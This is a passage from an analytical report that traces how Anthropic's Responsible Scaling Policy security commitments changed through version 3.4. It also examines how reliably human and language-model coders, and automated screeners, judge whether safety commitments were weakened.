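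These additions improve disclosure, which makes it more likely that someone notices weak security. Public criticism could then push Anthropic to fix it. But Anthropic could publish a candid report about inadequate security and still comply with the policy, so the reports do not replace a required level of protection.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. The row on ASL-3 protections has the same wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) as in version 3.0, so the core promise did not change, but several nearby edits affect when security measures apply or who learns about them.

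Version 3.1 redefined the threshold for automated research and made explicit that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it. That permission reassures readers about the company's intentions but adds no obligation. Version 3.2 strengthened oversight by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy, to demand an external review of a Risk Report. The Trust must also approve the reviewer.

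Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed it by giving significant help to, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support. Now the model must be able to replace a specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit from a small group of world leaders in the field, perhaps hundreds of people. This excludes some models that are very helpful but can't replace such a specialist. But the new threshold includes damage comparable to that of COVID-19, while the old one concerned damage far beyond it.

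The change is mixed, so it counts as a reduction under the permitted-conduct test, but its consequences for security are limited. For this row, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and most models near the threshold would already need ASL-3 protections because of the risk from ordinary biological weapons. Security at about RAND's fourth level appears only among the industry recommendations, so narrowing its trigger does not reduce what Anthropic was required to do.

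Version 3.4 redefined the research threshold again. Anthropic explained that a constant or slowing pace of AI progress would not cross it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Version 3.4 also limited who sees the complete Risk Reports. All staff with regular clearance used to receive them, but now Anthropic has to show them to at least 200 employees, and the rest get versions with minimal redactions. This reduces the number of people who could leak details that would help a thief, but it also means fewer people can notice a problem that Anthropic has redacted. The same revision requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public version.

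The policy page was last updated on 2 December 2026. Anthropic still lists version 3.4 as the current policy, so the update did not introduce a new version of the security commitments. The date alone does not show what changed on the page.

### Verdicts

| Step | Change | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Listed measures replaced by protection against named attackers | Reduced; change in overall level cannot be determined | High on the reduction |
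| 1.0 to 2.0 | Self-replication threshold became a checkpoint, research threshold added | Mixed, so reduced under the test | High |
| October 2024 | 17 planned controls published as non-binding | No effect on the minimum | High |
| 2.0 to 2.1 | No recorded change to ASL-3 security | Unchanged | Moderate |
| 2.1 to 2.2 | More insiders excluded | Reduced; size cannot be determined without access figures | High on the reduction |
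| 2.2 to 3.0 | "Maintain or improve" replaced the attacker-based standard | Cannot be determined | – |
| 2.2 to 3.0 | Fewer kinds of model need ASL-3 security | Reduced | High |
| 2.2 to 3.0 | General commitment to pause training dropped | Reduced | High |
| 2.2 to 3.0 | Weight deletion dropped | Reduced | High |
| 2.2 to 3.0 | Security audits left the policy | Cannot be determined without matching text in the compliance document | – |
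| 2.2 to 3.0 | Security against states became an industry recommendation | Reduced | High |
| 3.0 to 3.4 | ASL-3 protections | Unchanged | High |
| 3.2 to 3.3 | New threshold for novel weapons | Mixed, so reduced under the test; little effect on security | Moderate |
| 2 December 2026 | Policy page updated, version 3.4 still current | No new policy version; other changes to the page cannot be determined | High on the version |

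## How far reviewers agree and what their errors cost

The verdicts on Anthropic's policy come from one reading of the texts, and another screener might reach different verdicts from the same documents. The more often screeners disagree, the less weight a single report of a reduction deserves.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of commitments on which two screeners give the same answer, but it is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If two screeners each picked 5 of 100 commitments at random, without reading any, and marked those "weakened" and the rest "unchanged", they would still agree on about 90.

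Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares how often coders (the people or programs assigning labels) disagree with how often they would disagree if someone dealt out the same mix of labels at random:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The lazy screeners would score about 0. Krippendorff treats 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

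Alpha's correction for chance agreement makes it hard to interpret when nearly all the labels are the same. In one of Zhu's checks, coders agreed on whether a change was material in 93% of rows, yet alpha was only 0.43. About 93% of those rows were material, so random labels in that proportion would have disagreed on only 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 13% of them. The coders disagreed on 7%, which gives an alpha of roughly 0.46 from these rounded figures. If the rows had been evenly split between material and immaterial, chance disagreement would have been 50%, and 7% disagreement would have given an alpha of 0.86. A report should therefore state both alpha and the raw percentage.

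### Agreement in Zhu's study

Zhu checked the coding of all 710 rows by having the Claude model that did the first pass code them three more times, without access to any earlier codes. At least one of these repeats differed from Zhu's own codes on 249 rows. Zhu re-examined those rows, and fresh copies of the model then coded them again blind. Two other Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, coded a sample of 50 rows. The table gives alpha for each check.

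| Question | Three repeats, compared with each other | Blind re-coding of 249 disputed rows, compared with Zhu | Two second coders, compared with Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the change material? | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.94 and 1.00 |
| What happened to the commitment (weakened, strengthened, removed and so on)? | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 and 0.92 |
| Was the change announced, partially announced or silent? | 0.76 to 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.59 and 0.60 |

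Coders agreed well on direction. Even the 0.78 is fairly high, because the disputed rows were the ones most likely to divide coders.

Agreement on announcements was weaker, and for the second coders it fell below Krippendorff's minimum. Their results are also imprecise, with 95% intervals from about 0.3 to 0.8, because they rest on only 33 rows. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was fully or only partially announced. On the simpler question of whether the developer's account pointed to the change at all, each second coder agreed with Zhu on 94% of the 33 rows.

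Coders can agree on a label without settling whether the required minimum fell. Zhu first coded Anthropic's security-audit commitment as "removed" in version 3.0. All three repeats turned up a counterpart in Anthropic's compliance document, which states that security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed", so Zhu changed the code to "relocated". That sentence is less detailed than the old policy and comes from a July 2026 version of the document, so the overall effect on the minimum still can't be determined.

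### How re-coding changed the results

Zhu's re-examination, and a further review after the blind re-coding, changed one headline figure a great deal and the others very little.

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Silent changes, lenient rate | 53% | 30% |
| Silent changes, strict rate | 67% | 64% |
| Changed commitments that were weakened | 77% | 75% |
| Weakenings that were silent, strict rate | 75% | 70% |
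| Strengthenings that were silent, strict rate | 50% | 52% |

The lenient rate fell because the repeats had used the label "partially announced" far more often than Zhu had. Zhu then re-read the disputed rows, applying a fixed rule that a general mention counts if it is specific enough for a reader to find the affected commitments. The two steps moved 84 rows from silent to partially announced. The strict rate hardly changed because both labels count the same way towards it.

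Anyone who quotes the 30% should therefore also say what counted as a mention. The finding that developers mostly weakened the commitments they changed is much more robust, since the same re-coding changed the share of weakenings by two percentage points. The finding also held when second coders coded a sample, although they found a somewhat smaller share of weakenings in it (77% and 78%, against 85% under Zhu's codes). Narrative accounts had seemed to leave more changes unmentioned than itemised ones, but the evidence weakened from p = 0.07 to p = 0.13, and Zhu now reports the difference as not established.

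### What agreement between models leaves open

All of these coders were language models using a codebook that Zhu wrote. Zhu, who held the hypothesis being tested, also settled the coders' disputes. No other person coded the changes independently, which Zhu calls the study's most consequential limitation.

Coders who share a codebook can agree on labels even when the rule behind them is debatable. Zhu's codebook counts every mixed change as weakened, so two coders who recognise the same mixed change will give it the same label. Their agreement shows that they can follow the rule but doesn't show whether the rule is right.

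Models can also share mistakes. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) reports that three models from different companies agreed closely when labelling privacy policies, scoring 0.858 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. It warns against equating this with agreement between people, because the models probably share much of their training data and may have the same trouble with legal text. Zhu's coders are even less independent because they all come from one company.

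That company is Anthropic, whose own policy is among the documents they coded. The results show no obvious favouritism, since Anthropic's revisions from 1.0 to 2.0 and from 2.2 to 3.0 had some of the highest shares of weakening in the study. But coding by a human or a competitor's model would be a better check, and Zhu has published the instructions and the sample so that others can do this.

### People and models on similar texts

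The closest human comparison is in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026). Two experts read pairs of Chinese government directives and judged whether the later one continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed the earlier policy, or concerned a different policy. They agreed on 76% of 119 pairs. Their Cohen's kappa, which resembles alpha but is designed for two coders, was 0.53.

The experts agreed more on whether the two directives concerned the same policy (0.73) than on the full set of labels. When both judged that a directive continued, broadened or narrowed a policy, they chose the same one of those three labels in only 7 of 20 cases. Reversals were easier to label because they usually contain explicit repeal wording. Twenty cases is a small sample, and directives from separate documents are harder to compare than two versions of one framework. Even so, a screener has the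 same difficulty judging degree when a developer loosens a safeguard without deleting it.

Chang and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 without training them for the task. The models scored between 0.26 and 0.28 against expert labels, and three of the four were worst at identifying narrowing. All four are more than a year old, so current models may do better. A much smaller model trained on the experts' labels reached 0.52, about the same as the experts' agreement with each other.

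Agreement on other legal tasks has been both lower and higher. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), annotators judged whether a simplified legal sentence kept its legal meaning and reached an alpha of only 0.10. In *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025), three experts checked contracts into which a model had inserted contradictions, and their kappa scores were between 0.97 and 0.99. But an automatic filter had already discarded every contradiction that was not strong and meaningful, so the experts saw few borderline cases.

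Agreement depends at least as much on the instructions as on who follows them. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave three doctoral students and 13 models the same codebooks for 14 political science tasks. Agreement among the students, measured by alpha, ranged from about zero to 0.87 across tasks, and recent models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. On one task, a clearer codebook with explicit rules for mixed cases raised agreement among the students from 0.27 to 0.64, but two of the weaker models got worse with the longer instructions.

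Nakamura and colleagues also found that models tend to disagree with each other about the same texts that people disagree about. When a model and a person disagree about a reworded safeguard, the wording may be ambiguous, and neither may be wrong. A screener can run several models and send the passages they disagree about to a human reader, but this will miss mistakes that all the models share.

A person's answer is not always better than a model's. In *Decoding the Legalese* (2026), whenever a person and a model disagreed about a privacy policy, a second person chose the more accurate answer without knowing which was which. These second readers never significantly preferred the human answers overall, and they significantly preferred the model's on four kinds of label. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), models matched human agreement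 when labelling how companies share data with third parties, but fell slightly behind when labelling how companies collect data themselves. An independent human coder would still be valuable for safety frameworks, mainly because that person's mistakes would probably differ from the models'.

### What a 90% accurate screener gets wrong

A hypothetical screener flags 90% of weakened commitments and passes 90% of the rest. The chance that one of its flags is right depends on the share of commitments the developer weakened. The table shows how this screener would perform on two sets of revisions, with Zhu's codes taken as the correct answers.

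| | Zhu's 12 version pairs | Anthropic 3.0 to 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments traced | 536 | 60 |
| Actually weakened | 230 | 4 |
| Weakenings flagged | 207 | 3.6 |
| Weakenings missed | 23 | 0.4 |
| False flags | 30.6 | 5.6 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 87% | 39% |

In general, let w be the share of commitments that the developer weakened, s the share of those that the screener flags, and f the share of the others that it flags by mistake:

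share of flags that are correct = sw ÷ (sw + f(1 − w))

The screener performs equally well in both columns, but Anthropic's minor revision has 14 unweakened commitments for every weakened one, so even a low rate of false alarms produces more wrong flags than right ones. To catch 90% of the weakenings in that revision and have 90% of its flags be correct, the screener would have to flag fewer than 1% of the unweakened commitments.

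If a person checks the flags before anyone publishes them, false alarms do little harm, because reading roughly nine flagged commitments takes much less time than reading sixty. If the screener publishes automatically, most of its claims about a minor revision will be wrong, and readers may start to ignore the screener before a serious reduction occurs.

Requiring two screeners to agree would make their flags more reliable if their mistakes were independent. On Anthropic's revision, two such screeners would on average agree on 3.2 real weakenings and 0.6 false ones, so 85% of their joint flags would be correct. But they would miss 19% of weakenings, compared with the 10% that one screener would miss. Real screeners would gain less from this rule because they tend to make mistakes on the same ambiguous passages.

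Measuring a screener's error rates requires test cases with known answers. One way to create them is to revise a real framework so that some versions are weaker, some stronger and some only reworded, then count the weakenings the screener misses and the other revisions it wrongly flags. Roy Choudhury and colleagues similarly planted changes in contracts. In one detection task, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught more than 90% of the planted changes in one collection of contracts, but only about half of its positive answers were correct. Reporting only the share of changes it caught would have hidden these false positives.

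### Checks for fairness

**Hiding the developer's name may reduce bias.** A screener that expects one company to be careful and another to be careless may read the same sentence differently depending on which company wrote it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to evaluate statements with and without a named source. The models agreed closely when the source was hidden, but their agreement broke down when they were told who had written each statement. All of them rated statements less favourably when told that the author was Chinese.

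Hiding the name of an AI developer is harder, because terms such as "AI Safety Level" and "Preparedness Framework" identify the company. The screener's operator can replace these with neutral labels, but a model may still recognise a text from its training data. The operator can test the name's effect more directly by running the comparison twice, attributing the same two texts first to one company and then to another. If the verdict changes, it depends on the company named as well as the wording.

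A screener that expects revisions to weaken safeguards may find weakenings in harmless edits. To prevent this, the operator hides which version is newer by removing dates, version numbers and changelogs. The operator labels the texts A and B, asks the screener which one permits weaker safeguards, then swaps the labels and asks again. The screener should choose the same text both times.

Language models often fail this kind of test on other material. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, asked four models to choose the better of two news summaries. Reversing the order of the summaries changed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and the prompt layout. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistency rates from 25% to 76% for three smaller models comparing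 answers to questions. Models can also strongly favor one position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave answers that depended on the order in 908 comparisons, choosing the second text both times in 794 of them and the first text both times in only one.

These rates would probably be lower for a plainly deleted safeguard, because the summaries were very similar in quality. But a subtle wording change also gives a model little evidence to judge by, so presentation order could easily affect the result.

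The swap test works only if coders have a separate label for mixed changes, where each text permits something the other forbids. Under Zhu's rule, a coder would record a mixed change as a weakening whichever text came first. The coder would then appear to fail the test despite following the instructions.

**Reviewers should apply the same rules to strengthenings.** Zhu's totals allow a rough estimate of how the results would change if reviewers read every revision backwards, from the newer text to the older one. In the original order, 230 of the 479 material changes (48%) are weakenings. In reverse, the 76 strengthenings become weakenings and the 173 additions become removals, while the mixed changes still count as weakenings by rule. That gives about 300 weakenings, or 63%.

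The rules therefore flag many weakenings in whichever version comes second, so a large count of weakenings can't by itself show that a framework became weaker overall. This doesn't contradict Zhu's finding that developers mostly weakened the existing commitments they changed. A screener should give separate totals for weakenings, strengthenings, mixed changes and additions, so that swapping the versions only swaps the corresponding totals.

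Each verdict should quote the old and new wording and give a reason. Zhu did this for every row and ran 2,130 checks to confirm the quotations were genuine. A verdict can quote accurately and still be badly argued, but the quotations let a critic find the flaw quickly.

Quotations also help explain disagreements. When people and a model gave different answers about privacy policies, *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) sorted the causes into human error, model error, and more permissive or more restrictive readings by the model. Two screeners who disagree about "reasonable measures" may have made no error, but differ on what the phrase would allow a company to do. A third reader can compare their reasons without knowing who gave which.

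Screeners should be allowed to answer "cannot be determined", because otherwise they have to guess when the text doesn't settle the matter. But adding this option may not help much by itself. When Zarei and colleagues let models answer "equal", the models' verdicts became less consistent in six of eight settings, partly because a model would choose a winner when the options were shown in one order and "equal" when the order was reversed.

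A different combination worked better, in which the models judged four qualities separately, wrote down their analysis of each before comparing the summaries, and could answer "equal". In all eight settings, this reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65% compared with judging the same qualities without the written analysis or the "equal" option. Much of the gain came from abstaining. The models answered "equal" in both orders for more than half of the comparisons, and consistently picked a winner in only 9% to 29%. A screener that abstained that often would be consistent but of little use, so its consistency should be reported together with how often it reaches a verdict.

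### Should an unclear case count as a reduction?

The main argument for counting unclear cases is that the developer chose the wording. If reviewers didn't report vague text, a company could avoid criticism by replacing every named safeguard with "appropriate measures". The company can also resolve the doubt by adding a sentence, which an outsider usually can't do. If reviewers miss a reduction, it may go unnoticed for years.

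The main argument against this is that it treats the screener's uncertainty as a finding about the company. Developers would have less reason to tidy or clarify their frameworks if each edit risked a public accusation. Most accusations about a minor revision could be false, as in the example of the 90% accurate screener. The totals would also depend on how cautious the screener was.

The best choice depends on what follows from a report. Let p be the probability that a change is a reduction, M the cost of missing a real one and F the cost of a false report. Reporting it does more good than harm when

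p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false report, the screener should report any change that has more than a 10% probability of being a reduction in safeguards. This threshold suits reports used only to request an explanation from the developer. If the finding could lead to a fine, a false report is much more harmful, and the screener should require correspondingly stronger evidence.

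The right answer also depends on the cause of the doubt. If the new wording replaces a named measure with whatever the developer considers adequate, the screener should report a reduction of unknown size. If the doubt is about how well a definite set of controls works, or about a document the screener can't obtain, the screener should answer "cannot be determined."

Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing ambiguous texts into one category can raise agreement while making the results less valid. They propose calculating totals twice, counting all ambiguous cases first as no and then as yes. Of the 14 verdicts on Anthropic's policy, eight are reductions and two are undetermined, so the number of reductions is between eight and ten. New evidence about the two undetermined cases, such as the withdrawn versions of the compliance document, could narrow that range.
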